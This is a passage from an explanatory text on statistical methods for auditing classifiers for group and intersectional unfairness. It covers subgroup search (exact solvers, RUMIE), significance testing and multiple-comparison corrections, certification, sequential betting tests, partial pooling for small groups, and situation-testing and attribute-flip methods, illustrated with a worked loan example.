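Linear growth can still require large samples. With ten attributes and 1,000 people in each group, the formula gives a margin of 0.44 at 95% confidence, which is too wide to be useful. Reducing the margin to 0.05 takes about 78,000 people in each group. The formula covers the worst case and real errors are usually smaller, but an auditor with a few thousand records can't use it to certify a model.

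The auditor gives the solver one on-off switch for each attribute value. Turning on "female" and "under 30", for example, defines the group of women under 30. Constraints place a person in the group if and only if they have every value that is switched on. The solver looks for the combination of switches that gives the largest discrepancy. It calculates upper limits on the discrepancy for whole sets of combinations and discards any set that can't beat the best group found so far. Once it has checked or discarded every combination, it has proved that no other group has a larger discrepancy. The toolkit by Matilla and colleagues gives auditors this search and a separate test of whether the bias against one named group stays within a chosen tolerance.

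Němeček and colleagues compared the search with Kearns and colleagues' GerryFair on five datasets from a 2018 US census survey of California. The datasets had 4 to 12 protected attributes and up to 56 million conjunctions. They used samples of 50,000 people and audited the recorded outcomes, treating them as a perfect classifier's predictions. For conjunctions, the solver proved its answers optimal, and both measures led to the same groups, as the theorem guarantees.

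For linear groups, the solver did not finish within its time limit of 10,000 seconds, but it consistently found notably larger violations than GerryFair. The comparison slightly favoured the solver, which often started from GerryFair's answer and so could hardly do worse. Even so, the size of the improvement means that GerryFair could pass a model as fair when a group's violation exceeds the allowed limit.

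The solver was also reasonably fast, finding the same conjunctions in ten minutes as in longer runs, though five minutes was sometimes too short. When Němeček and colleagues used all the records instead of samples, the search for linear groups usually came close to its final answer within minutes. On the largest dataset, with about 379,000 people, the search took around 1.3 hours to overtake GerryFair.

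Conjunctions are much easier to explain than linear groups. On data about travel times to work, the worst conjunction was "female and white". The worst linear group was defined by a weighted sum of 18 terms, and a manager or judge could not tell from reading it who belonged to the group. Conjunctions again have the drawback of needing ranges, and Němeček and colleagues acknowledge that these can affect which group comes out worst.

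When an exact search finds a group with a particular gap, anyone can check that gap by counting. The claim that no group has a larger gap is less secure because it depends on the solver. Hsu and colleagues warn that commercial solvers get some of their speed from rounding and from complicated shortcuts that can make them wrongly report that no solution exists. An auditor certifying a model should check the result with a second solver or, where possible, by listing the rules.

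### RUMIE: soft groups, then a decision tree

The exact search handles categories well but needs ranges for numerical attributes. RUMIE, short for "revealing unfair models by mining interpretable evidence", accepts exact values and returns its result as a small decision tree. Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Unfair Models by Mining Interpretable Evidence*, define the discrimination score of a group S as

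DScore(S) = P(favourable | outside S) − P(favourable | S)

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means people in the group get favourable predictions less often than everyone else. Unlike the weighted violation, it distinguishes disadvantaged groups from favoured ones. For a disadvantaged group with share s, the weighted violation equals s × (1 − s) × DScore.

Searching for the best group directly is difficult because each person is either in or out, so the score changes in jumps. RUMIE makes membership a matter of degree. It gives every person a probability of belonging to the group, using logistic regression:

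P(x in S) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x))

Here x is the person's list of attributes and θ is a list of weights, one per attribute. Small changes in the weights now cause small changes in the expected score, so the program can adjust the weights step by step in the direction that raises the score. This is gradient descent, the method used to train most neural networks.

The program maximises

expected DScore − λ × C(k, θ)

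while keeping the expected size of the group between a fraction α and a fraction β of the population. The size limits matter because the score, unlike the violation, ignores how many people are affected. Without limits, a single rejected applicant could give a score close to the maximum. Bajaj and colleagues suggest setting the limits according to the owner's policy. For example, a bank might decide that its policy is breached only if the model disadvantages at least 20% of its clients.

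The second term keeps the description short. The auditor chooses k, the largest number of attributes that may define the group. C is the average absolute value of all the weights except the k largest, and λ sets how strongly the program penalises it. The penalty pushes the other weights towards zero without shrinking the k largest. After the last step, the program sets any remaining small weights to exactly zero and puts everyone with a membership probability of at least 0.5 in the group.

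A list of five weights is still hard to explain, so RUMIE trains a decision tree to separate the group from everyone else using the k chosen attributes. It then prunes the tree in small steps, stopping before the group breaks the size limits. The remaining branches give the rules. Pruning may change the group, and usually lowers its score a little. The score could fall further, because the pruning procedure checks only the group's size, so an auditor should compare the scores before and after pruning.

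### What RUMIE found

Bajaj and colleagues demonstrated the method on three datasets, allowing up to five attributes and requiring the group to contain between 45% and 55% of the people.

| Dataset | Favourable prediction | Disadvantaged group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (48,842 people) | Income above $50,000 | Unmarried people | 0.40 |
| German Credit (1,000 people) | Low credit risk | Everyone except men who own a house and have a short loan | 0.22 |
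| COMPAS (6,172 people) | Low risk of reoffending | Everyone except people over 25 with at most three prior offences | 0.45 |

In the Adult dataset, the model predicted a high income for 44% of married people and 4% of unmarried people. In the German Credit dataset, it predicted low risk for 87% of the favoured men and 67% of women.

They also compared RUMIE's speed with that of an exhaustive search, two pattern-mining programs and Themis, which tests software on invented cases. Each method had a limit of 5,000 seconds. RUMIE always takes 2,500 optimisation steps, so its running time hardly changed with the number of attributes allowed in the description. On Adult, which has 100 attributes after processing, all the other methods ran out of time when descriptions could use four or eight attributes. On COMPAS, which has ten attributes, most of the other methods were fast, and the exhaustive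 search was faster than RUMIE when descriptions could use two attributes.

RUMIE also found groups with higher scores in most of the comparisons, partly because of how the comparisons were set up. Each of the other methods returns a single conjunction, and every added condition shrinks the group that the conjunction describes. When a group must contain 45% of the population, few conjunctions with more than one or two conditions qualify. RUMIE can instead join several groups together, as it did in German Credit. The time limit also cut the exhaustive search short in many runs.

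### How far the evidence goes

These results are evidence only of disparities, although Bajaj and colleagues call them "solid evidence" of unfairness. In all three demonstrations, they treated every attribute as sensitive, including prior offences and loan length. Any useful model for predicting reoffending will give higher risk scores to people with many prior offences, so COMPAS would probably score highly on this measure even if it were entirely fair. An auditor can avoid the problem by giving RUMIE only protected attributes, though the resulting gap may still need adjusting for legitimate factors.

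The finding about marriage has a similar weakness. The score compares only favourable rates, so even an accurate model will produce a gap if married people in the data are more likely to earn over $50,000. Slice Finder, which looks for errors instead, singled out married people on the same census data, so two sound programs can point to opposite groups.

Bajaj and colleagues also read the German Credit tree as showing discrimination by sex, but that claim would need a comparison of women with similar men. The tree compares all women with only those men who own a house and have a short loan. The score of 0.22 implies that the model predicted low risk for about 65% of the whole disadvantaged group. For women the figure was 67%, so the men in that group must have done slightly worse than the women.

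The minimum group sizes in the demonstrations excluded the narrow groups for which auditors most need a search. For example, DivExplorer found a problem affecting black men with more than three prior offences, a group far too small to meet a minimum of 45%. In Adult, the pruned tree has only one split, on marriage, so checking single attributes would have found the same result. Bajaj and colleagues used minimum sizes of 10% and 25% when comparing methods, but their case studies don't describe the groups found at those settings.

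None of the case studies includes a significance test. Bajaj and colleagues say they borrow the idea of hypothesis testing, by assuming that the model is fair and looking for the most extreme evidence against this. A real test would also estimate how extreme the evidence would be if the model were fair. They repeated their comparisons on ten resampled versions of each dataset, which shows how stable the methods are but not whether a gap is due to chance. Chance is an implausible explanation for a 40-point gap between two halves of 48,842 people, but it would be a serious concern for a group of 100 people in German Credit.

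The mathematics also contains a small error. The favourable rate in a soft group is a ratio of two uncertain quantities, and RUMIE replaces the average of the ratio with the ratio of the averages. Bajaj and colleagues justify this by saying that the two quantities are independent, but both depend on who is in the group, and the two results could differ even if the quantities were independent. Suppose one approved person is certainly in the group and one rejected person has a 50% chance of being in it. The approval rate is equally likely to be 100% or 50%, so it averages 75%. RUMIE's formula gives 1/1.5, or 67%.

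With thousands of people the difference is negligible. The program calculates the final score from the finished group, so the error can't inflate the reported gap, though it can steer the search towards a group with a slightly smaller gap. More importantly, the search may stop when no small change to the group increases the gap, even though a worse-treated group exists elsewhere. The reported score is therefore a lower bound on the worst gap, as with the regression shortcut. RUMIE is most useful for quickly finding candidate groups when there are many numerical attributes. For categories, the exact search is better because it gives both a readable rule and a proof.

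### Scoring the loan example

The three measures give different numbers for the same applicants:

| Group | Share of applicants | Approved | Weighted violation | Discrepancy | RUMIE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Older men | 25% | 40% | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.133 |
| Younger men | 25% | 60% | 0.025 | 0.10 | −0.133 |
| Older men and younger women | 50% | 40% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

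An exact search over conjunctions would find a four-way tie between the combinations of sex and age, and might return younger men, whom the bank favours. RUMIE's score would rule them out. But with the size limits from its case studies, RUMIE would find no gap, because older men are too few and the only groups of the right size that it can describe by sex and age are men, women, younger people and older people. Even with looser limits, a search that started with all its weights at zero would stay there, because no small change to the weights raises the score.

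The last group is the worst on every measure. It combines the two sets of applicants with a 40% approval rate. No conjunction can describe it, because "older and male" leaves out the younger women, and dropping either condition adds people with a 60% approval rate.

A linear rule can't describe the group of older men and younger women either. Suppose the rule gives m points for being male and o points for being older, and includes everyone with at least t points. Including older men requires m + o ≥ t, and including younger women, who have no points, requires 0 ≥ t, so m + o ≥ 2t. But excluding younger men requires m < t and excluding older women requires o < t, so m + o < 2t, which is a contradiction.

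A decision tree could easily describe the group by splitting on sex and then on age, but RUMIE's tree only redescribes a group that the linear rule has already found. If the auditor adds a column that records each person's combination of sex and age, a linear rule can give one point each to "older man" and "younger woman", and both RUMIE and the regression shortcut can find the group. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, so adding a column for each pair is practical, but larger combinations soon require too many columns.

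## Testing whether a gap is real

A gap in approval rates between groups can come from the model or from chance, because a different set of applicants would have produced slightly different rates. Chance matters even if the auditor has every decision the bank has made, because the auditor wants to know how the model treats similar applicants in general, including next year's.

### Sampling error

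In the loan example, the bank approved 200 of 500 older men (40%) and 800 of the other 1,500 applicants (53.3%), a gap of 13.3 points. The standard error measures how much such a gap typically varies from one sample to the next:

SE = √(r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two approval rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people. The standard error is 2.5 points, and the gap divided by the standard error is z, about 5.2. If the model treated older men like everyone else, z would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 in only 5% of samples, and by convention a gap with a z outside that range is statistically significant. Fewer than one in a million such samples would have a z as far from zero as 5.2. The 95% confidence interval, which is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 8.4 to 18.3 points.

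With 20 people instead of 500 in each combination of sex and age, the same percentages give a standard error of 12.7 points and a z of about 1.05. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about 29% of samples.

### Why the worst of many groups looks bad

Suppose a bank decides every application by tossing a coin, so that everyone has a 50% chance of approval, and an auditor compares 1,000 separate groups of 100 applicants. Each group's measured approval rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the lowest of the 1,000 rates will usually be around 34%. A search program would put that group at the top of its list. Its gap would be statistically significant in an ordinary test at the 5% level, as would the gaps for about 50 of the 1,000 groups.

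The simplest remedy is to split the records at random, search one half and test the result on the other. The second half played no part in choosing the group, so the coin-tossing bank's unlucky group will usually return to about 50%. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, suggest this when there are infinitely many possible groups, as when an age limit could fall anywhere. They use a regression tree fitted to one half to pick the groups, then test those groups on the other.

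Splitting the data leaves less of it for each test. In the loan example, it would reduce the z for older men from 5.2 to about 3.7, which is still well above 1.96.

The auditor can instead keep all the records and demand stronger evidence. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. For the eight groups in the loan example, the limit for z rises from 1.96 to 2.73, and older men pass easily. (Eight is slightly too strict. Comparing men with everyone else is the same test as comparing women with everyone else, so there are really six tests.)

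The limit rises slowly in these figures. The last two columns give the number of people needed in each of two equally sized groups for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the approval rate.

| Tests | Limit for z | Fall from 50% to 40% | Fall from 50% to 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 385 | 1,562 |
| 8 | 2.73 | 627 | 2,545 |
| 9,765,624 | 5.84 | about 2,200 | about 8,900 |

The last row is for ten attributes with four values each. If the auditor had found the older men in a search that large, their z of 5.2 would not be enough. Splitting the records would still work, with a z of 3.7 against a limit of 1.96, provided the search of the first half picked out older men rather than a group whose gap arose by chance. It might not, so it is sensible to test several candidate groups on the second half and correct for that small number of tests.

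The number of tests has to include every group whose gap the program examined, not only the groups it reported. Groups the program skipped for being too small don't count, because it dropped them without examining their decisions. A minimum group size therefore makes the correction milder.

Bonferroni can be too strict for an auditor who wants a list of groups to investigate. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. It sorts the p-values (each the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance) from smallest to largest and compares the k-th of m with k/m × 5%. It then flags every group up to the last one that passes. Suppose the three smallest of ten p-values are 0.001, 0.008 and 0.012, and the rest are above 0.2. The first three limits are 0.005, 0.010 and 0.015, so the procedure flags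 all three groups. Bonferroni would apply a limit of 0.005 to every group and flag only the first.

### Power and the minimum detectable gap

A test's power is its chance of detecting a gap that exists. The sample sizes in the table come from

n = (z limit + 0.84)² × (r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)) / (r₁ − r₂)²

where 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed. If the comparison group is very large, so that its rate is almost certain, the smaller group needs only about half as many people, or roughly 190 for the ten-point fall.

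The auditor can also rearrange the formula to find the smallest gap the sample would probably reveal. For a single test at 80% power, this minimum detectable gap is about 2.8 standard errors. For the 500 older men, that is 7 points. With 20 people per cell, it is about 36 points, and a test would detect a true gap of 13.3 points less than a fifth of the time.

Comparing error rates takes larger samples because each rate is calculated from only some of the people in a group. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) note in *KAISEN* that a comparison of true positive rates depends on the number of positive cases in the smaller group, not on its total size. If 5% of patients have a disease, finding 385 cases in each group takes about 7,700 patients per group.

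Roy and colleagues also point out that an audit can come back clean because there is no disparity, because the auditor examined the wrong features, or because the group was too small, and the printed result looks the same in each case. They audited artificial patient data for 16 diseases and 15 attributes, and counted the diseases for which each attribute showed a significant gap. That count had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap, but 0.78 with the gap divided by the smallest detectable gap. Which attributes show significant gaps therefore depends partly on how much data there is for each.

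With very large samples, a test can detect real gaps that may be too small to matter. For example, between two groups of 50,000 people, a one-point gap in approval rates near 50% gives a z of about 3.2. An auditor can deal with this by choosing a tolerance in advance, say 5 points, and testing whether the gap exceeds it.

### Adapting the test to the size of the group

Many audits skip testing and compare the measured gap with a fixed limit, such as 10 points. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) object that this treats a group of 10 people like a group of 10,000. They propose two tests and choose between them based on how many people were approved and how many were rejected, both inside and outside the group.

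If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor uses the confidence interval described above. (Ferrara and colleagues derive the standard error from a more general theorem, which gives the same formula for approval rates.) The group's gap is significant if the interval excludes zero.

If any count is below 30, that interval becomes unreliable and the auditor uses a Bayesian test. The test starts from a flat prior, which treats every combination of the four underlying probabilities as equally plausible, and updates it with the observed counts. The auditor then draws many sets of probabilities from the updated distribution and calculates the gap for each. The middle 95% of these gaps form a credible interval, which the auditor again checks for zero. In the small version of the loan example, the bank approved 8 of 20 older men and 32 of the 60 other applicants. The credible interval for older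 men's approval rate runs from roughly 36 points below everyone else's to 11 points above it. Because this range includes zero, the data don't establish whether the gap is real.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculated how many rejections a small group needs before the test can show a disadvantage. If a model rejects half of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least nine rejections. If it rejects 30%, six rejections are enough for a group of that size. If it rejects 90%, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected. A simple calculation gives nearly the same answer. If each applicant has a 90% chance of rejection, the chance that all 35 are rejected is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%, which is the most a two-sided 5% test allows in one direction. An employer that rejects 90% of applicants could therefore reject all 34 applicants from a minority group without producing a significant gap.

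They tried the method on 20 random splits of both the COMPAS reoffending data and the Adult census data. A fixed limit of 10 points flagged some small groups whose intervals included zero and missed a gap in a large group whose interval excluded it. The fixed limit flagged one small COMPAS group in about half the splits, while the test consistently found no significant gap for that group. No single limit on Kearns and colleagues' weighted violation could separate the significant gaps from the rest.

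This clearly improves on a fixed limit, but the published procedure tests each group at the 5% level, so an auditor who applies it to hundreds of groups still has to correct for the number of tests.

### Certifying and flagging many groups at once

Cherian and Candès use the bootstrap to bound the gaps for all groups together. The auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the audit records, with replacement, so some people appear several times and others not at all. The auditor then recalculates every group's gap and records the largest change from the original values. After several hundred repetitions, the auditor can estimate how large the worst error is likely to be and put a margin around every gap so that all the bounds hold together with, say, 95% probability. The margins stay valid even if the auditor picks out the worst group afterwards. Because the gaps of overlapping groups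 move together in each new sample, the method also gives narrower margins than Bonferroni.

Tiny groups would ruin this calculation, because their gaps vary so much that the largest movement would always come from one of them. Cherian and Candès therefore scale the movements by group size. For groups above a minimum share of the sample, such as 1%, the margin grows at the usual rate, by about 40% each time the group's size halves. Below that share, it quadruples with each halving.

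They separate two tasks. Certifying a group means stating that its gap is within a tolerance, and the method limits the chance of issuing even one false certificate. Flagging a group means stating that its gap exceeds the tolerance, and here the method limits only the false discovery rate, using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, because they consider a false certificate more harmful than a false flag. That is right for an internal check, where a flag leads to further investigation. If the auditor plans to publish a list of flagged groups or use it in court, it is safer to limit the chance of even one false flag.

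In simulations with a 10% limit on false certificates, the method worked well in large samples but issued slightly too many false certificates in small ones. In the hardest test, where every range of the data was exactly at the tolerance, it issued a false certificate in 14.5% of trials with 100 records and 9.5% with 1,600. Certification also required a lot of data. In another simulation, with 100 records, the method certified only 14.5% of the ranges that should have been certified, rising to 71% with 1,600. Flagging was more cautious than necessary, with false flags on Californian census data staying well below the 10% limit at every sample size.

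Cherian and Candès audited COMPAS scores for 6,781 defendants, searching for combinations of race, sex and age with false positive rates at least 5 percentage points above average. The method flagged younger African-American defendants, but also nearly every other group under 25, so the gap affects young defendants more generally. They also measured the share of people rated high risk who went on to reoffend. With 90% confidence, this share was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for African-American than for white defendants. It was significantly below average for women, women under 25 and white women under 25. These gaps are probably not due to chance, but a real gap in error rates can still come from differences in the groups' underlying risks.

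### Replacing the bootstrap with weights

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, avoid resampling. Their method gives every record a weight, starting with equal weights, and asks how far the weights must change before every group's gap disappears. If small changes are enough, the data are compatible with no gap. The test statistic is

−2 × Σ log(n × pᵢ)

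where pᵢ is the new weight of record i and n is the number of records. If there are no gaps, the statistic follows a known distribution (chi-squared, with one degree of freedom per group), so the auditor can look up the limit.

In tests on 2,000 simulated datasets per setting, each with 2,000 to 8,000 records, the method's 95% regions contained the true gaps 94% to 95% of the time, compared with 89% to 93% for the bootstrap's. With ten groups and 4,000 records, the simulations took 50 minutes with the bootstrap and 28 minutes with the new method. A variant that measures changes in the weights by squared distance took about two seconds and was nearly as accurate.

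The speed matters for large audits, but the comparison puts the bootstrap at an unfair disadvantage. Tang and colleagues used Cherian and Candès's basic version of the bootstrap, without the scaling that makes it practical for small groups. Their simulated groups also never overlapped, whereas groups such as "women" and "younger women" do.

A more serious problem is that Tang and colleagues' procedure certifies a model as fair whenever the test fails to find a significant gap. On the small version of the loan example, with 20 people per cell, the statistic is 3.2 and the limit for four groups is 9.5, so the procedure would certify the bank's model even though approval rates differ by 20 points between younger men and younger women. Cherian and Candès's certificates require evidence that the gap is small, so a shortage of data counts against the model's owner. An auditor who reads "certified"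 in a report should find out which kind of certification it means.

### Testing while decisions arrive

Many auditors monitor a model after deployment. If they run an ordinary 5% significance test every month on a growing sample and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises with each test. It reaches about 19% after ten evenly spaced tests, and a false alarm becomes almost certain with enough of them.

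Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve this with an imaginary gambler who bets that the model is unfair. She starts with a wealth of 1. In each round, the auditor takes one decision from each group, and her wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ × (Ŷ₀ − Ŷ₁)

Here Ŷ₀ and Ŷ₁ are the two decisions (1 for approval, 0 for rejection), and λ is a stake that the auditor chooses before seeing them. If the groups have the same approval rate, no choice of stakes makes her wealth grow on average. By Ville's inequality, her wealth then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. She can therefore check her wealth after each pair of decisions and declare a gap as soon as it reaches 20.

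In the loan example, the bank approves 60% of younger men and 40% of younger women. With the stake fixed at 0.4, the gambler's wealth rises by 40% when the bank approves the man and rejects the woman, which happens in 36% of pairs. It falls by 40% in the opposite case, which happens in 16%. At the average rate of growth, her wealth reaches 20 after about 76 pairs. An ordinary test planned in advance would need about 95 people per group for 80% power. In practice the gambler has to learn the best stake from earlier rounds, so she will usually take longer. For eight groups, a Bonferroni correction raises the target from 20 to 160.

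The method can also test whether a gap exceeds a tolerance, and it allows for changes in the model, the population or the way the auditor samples cases. Chugg and colleagues demonstrated it on credit, census and insurance data. If the audit ends before her wealth reaches 20, the auditor can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and declare a gap if her wealth is at least 20 times that number. This optional step is mathematically valid and increases power, but it is harder to recommend because few courts or managers would accept a finding that depended on a random draw.

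Other ways of monitoring need tuning. Roy and colleagues tested CUSUM, an established method that adds up deviations over time, and found that an alarm threshold tuned on one simulated set of patients did not transfer to another.

### Groups too small to test

A benchmark in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* shows how quickly statistical power falls as the number of positive cases shrinks. The simulated model correctly identified 85% of positive cases in a large reference group but only 70% in some smaller groups, a planted gap of 0.15. The test detected that gap in about 9% of runs when a group had 5 positive cases, 52% when it had 30 and 95% when it had 120. It also falsely detected a gap in about 7% of groups that had none. With only 5 positive cases, a test result therefore gives almost no evidence about whether a gap is real, whether or not it is significant.

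Real datasets have the same problem. For an ordinary model trained on the German Credit data, the paper's audit of 31 groups found an average of 0.3 significant gaps in true positive rates. On COMPAS, it found 27 among 35 groups. The German model may be fairer, but its groups averaged only about 11 positive cases in the training half of the data, and an audit of groups that small would usually find nothing.

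Auditors often omit small groups or merge them into a category such as "other", as *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) points out. Merging helps only if the model treats the merged groups alike. In the loan example, merging younger and older women would hide the problem.

Partial pooling is a compromise. A hierarchical model treats the groups' true rates as scattered around a common average and moves each measured rate towards it:

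estimate = w × group's own rate + (1 − w) × average rate

w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups, which the model estimates from the data, and SE is the standard error of the group's own rate. Suppose the average approval rate is 50% and τ is 10 points. A group of 500 with a measured rate of 40% gets an estimate of 40.5%, while a group of 20 with the same rate gets 45.5%. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026), a study of treatment effects in health data, uses such a model because separate estimates can exaggerate the differences between small groups.

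The evidence for pooling is fairly good. The structured regression paper reports considerably more accurate estimates than the standard approach, even for groups with fewer than 25 people. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) compares several statistical models with raw group rates. Its hierarchical model was not the best on any dataset, but it was the only one that beat the raw rates on all of them. *Model-based metrics* (2021) reports much narrower confidence intervals for small groups, but notes that pooling makes the groups' estimates depend on one another.

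That dependence can hide unfairness to people with a particular combination of attributes. A pooling model with only separate effects for sex and age would miss the gaps in the loan example, as Kearns and colleagues' regression shortcut does, so the auditor needs to include terms for the combinations. Even then, pooling will understate the difference for a small group that the classifier really does treat unlike the others, so the raw estimates should appear beside the pooled ones.

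Collecting more data is the better solution when possible. The auditor can sample the small group more heavily or combine several years of records, as long as the model has not changed. But a bank with 20 older male applicants a year would need nearly ten years to collect the 190 required to detect a ten-point gap against a large comparison group.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating a group without a significant gap as unresolved and reporting its size, raw gap, confidence interval and minimum detectable gap. If the auditor suspects harm in a group too small to test, the paper recommends using other evidence, such as the features the model uses, how the protected attribute could influence the outcome, and the organisation's documented practices. For example, an auditor can tell without a significance test that a rule rejecting everyone without a permanent address excludes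 homeless applicants.

### The objection that caution abandons small minorities

If auditors act only on statistically significant gaps, the smallest minorities get the least protection. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) propose a principle of minimal justice, under which the standard of fairness should not be lower for some groups than for others, particularly for groups that have faced discrimination. They mainly criticise Kearns and colleagues' practice of multiplying a gap by the group's share of the population. This weighting also discourages owners from collecting more data on a small group, because a 70-point gap counts as 0.007 if the group makes up 1% of the records but as 0.14 if new data raises its share to 20%.

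Significance tests don't use a group's share of the population, but a gap must still be larger to reach significance if the group has few members. This doesn't change the standard of fairness, since a non-significant result means only that the evidence is weak. But that distinction is little help to the people affected if everyone treats "not significant" as "fair".

Himmelreich and colleagues' own answer is to consider who should bear the burden of proof. They set a minimum level of performance, c, for every group, and calculate

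m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

where m is the model's measured accuracy in the group and n the group's size. An "optimist" presumes the model fair and rejects it only if the upper end of this range is below c for some group. A "pessimist" presumes it unfair and accepts it only if the lower end is above c for every group. Suppose c is 75% and the model is right about 80% of the people in two groups, one of 500 and one of 20. The ranges are 77% to 83% for the large group and 65% to 95% for the small one. The optimist passes the model and the pessimist does not, because nobody has shown that it works well enough for the small group.

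The pessimist's test gives owners a reason to collect data on minorities, while the optimist's may give them a reason not to. Himmelreich and colleagues checked this on 18 datasets and found that even the optimist's measure tended to improve as they added data. But they retrained the models each time, so the extra data could have improved the models. An owner who only collects more test data for a finished model could still get a worse result on the optimist's test.

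With thousands of groups, some will have only one or two members, and no reasonable model could pass the pessimist's test. The formula also fails when a model makes no errors in a group, because the margin becomes zero and three correct predictions would seem to prove perfect accuracy. An exact calculation shows only that accuracy is probably above 37% in that case. Showing that it is above 90% requires at least 29 people and no errors.

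Mistaking a chance gap for a real one can also hurt people. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* warns that training a model to remove chance gaps makes its predictions worse without making it fairer. The paper notes that a looser significance level would protect smaller groups but reduce accuracy somewhat, which may be acceptable where the harm is severe.

The burden of proof should depend on the decision that follows. A hospital deciding whether to use a diagnostic model can reasonably demand evidence that the model works for each sizeable group of patients, and keep relying on doctors' judgement for groups where that evidence is missing. A regulator who wants to fine a company for discrimination should have to show that the gap is real.

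## Comparing matched people and altered cases

A gap that holds up under testing still needs an explanation. One way to look for it is to compare the model's decisions on two cases that differ in a protected attribute and little else. The second case can be a real person with a similar record or an altered copy of the first.

The result depends on what the auditor holds fixed, as the example of the bank in an earlier section shows. The bank's model does not use sex, but it approves only 20% of younger applicants who have had a break in employment, against 70% of those who have not. Breaks have no effect on repayment, but 300 of the 500 younger women have had one, compared with only 100 of the 500 younger men, which causes the 20-point gap in their approval rates.

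### Comparing real people

In a traditional situation test, two people with matching qualifications but, say, different ethnic backgrounds apply for the same job or flat. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, adapted the idea to records of past decisions. For each member of a protected group, the program finds the k most similar people inside the group and the k most similar people outside it, then compares their rejection rates:

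difference = (rejected neighbours inside the group) / k − (rejected neighbours outside the group) / k

If the difference exceeds a tolerance that the auditor has set, the program labels the person as a victim of discrimination.

Suppose a bank has rejected a younger woman and the auditor sets k at 4. The bank also rejected three of the four women most like her, but only one of the four men most like her. The difference is 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5, above a tolerance of, say, 0.2.

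Four neighbours are too few for much confidence. If a bank decided every application by tossing a coin, about 14% of applicants would show a difference of at least 0.5. Using more neighbours reduces this noise but includes people who are less alike.

The auditor also has to define "similar", a difficulty Dwork and colleagues faced with individual fairness. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes a method by Lenders and Calders that learns from data how much weight each attribute should get. But learning the weights doesn't settle which attributes are legitimate. In the bank example above, matching people on employment breaks makes the difference disappear, just as adjusting for those breaks removed the gap.

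*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2023) tries to fix this by choosing the male neighbours differently. It uses a causal model to estimate what the woman's record would have looked like had she been a man, then finds the men most similar to that altered record. If the causal model implies that she would not have taken the break, the program compares women who took breaks (80% rejected) with men who didn't (30% rejected), a difference of 0.5. In two test scenarios, the method found more cases than ordinary situation testing. The higher count isn't necessarily more accurate, though, because every extra case depends on the causal model.

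### Changing one attribute and rerunning the model

An auditor with black-box access can create the second case instead of looking for it. The simplest way is an attribute flip, in which the auditor changes only the protected attribute, runs the model again and checks whether the decision changes.

In *Fairness Testing*, Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) automated this with a program called Themis. It generates random inputs from a list of the values each attribute can take, then tries every other value of the protected attribute for each one. The causal discrimination score is the share of inputs for which at least one of these changes alters the decision. Themis keeps sampling until the score's margin of error is small enough.

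Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 classifiers trained on census or credit data, 12 of them designed to avoid discrimination. One decision tree, trained not to discriminate by sex, gave men and women favourable predictions at rates only 0.5 percentage points apart. Yet changing a person's sex reversed its prediction in 11% of cases. The tree favoured women in some of these cases and men in others, so the differences cancelled out in the average, as in the loan example. The tree reversed 38% of its predictions when Themis changed a person's race.

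The score counts a person if any combination of changes reverses the prediction, so it can be high because there are many combinations to try. For one ordinary classifier, changing race reversed only 0.05% of predictions, but changing race, country of birth or both, with dozens of countries to try, reversed 98%. Small differences between scores may also be noise. Galhotra and colleagues proved that the causal score can never be lower than the gap in favourable rates, but several of their measured scores are lower. In one case the score is 7.2% and the gap is 8.9%.

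Flipping an attribute does not detect discrimination through a proxy. The bank's model never uses sex, so flipping it changes no decisions and the score is zero, despite the 20-point gap. Galhotra and colleagues give a similar example, in which a lender considers only income and savings but approves more older people because they tend to have more of both. Themis can measure such a gap if the auditor supplies realistic cases, but the result is a difference in rates, not the effect of a flip.

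Flipping an attribute can also create implausible people. Census records include a person's relationship to the rest of the household, so changing only "male" to "female" can produce a female husband. A model is trained on few such people, if any, so its predictions for them may reveal little about how it treats real people. Random inputs make this worse because they give rare or impossible combinations as much weight as common ones. It is safer to start from real applications, change any linked entries as well, and discard implausible results. If the decision still changes, the auditor has strong evidence that the model uses the attribute. If no decision changes, the auditor can rule out direct use of the attribute in the cases tested, but not discrimination by proxy.

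### Matching one whole group to another

FlipTest, which Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) present in *FlipTest*, pairs whole groups instead of looking for each person's nearest neighbours. For two groups of n people, it looks for the one-to-one pairing f that minimises

(1/n) × Σ c(xᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is a woman's record, f(xᵢ) is the record of the man paired with her, and c is the cost of pairing them, which grows with the distance between their records. Mathematicians call this optimal transport, because the same calculation finds the cheapest way to move goods from one set of places to another.

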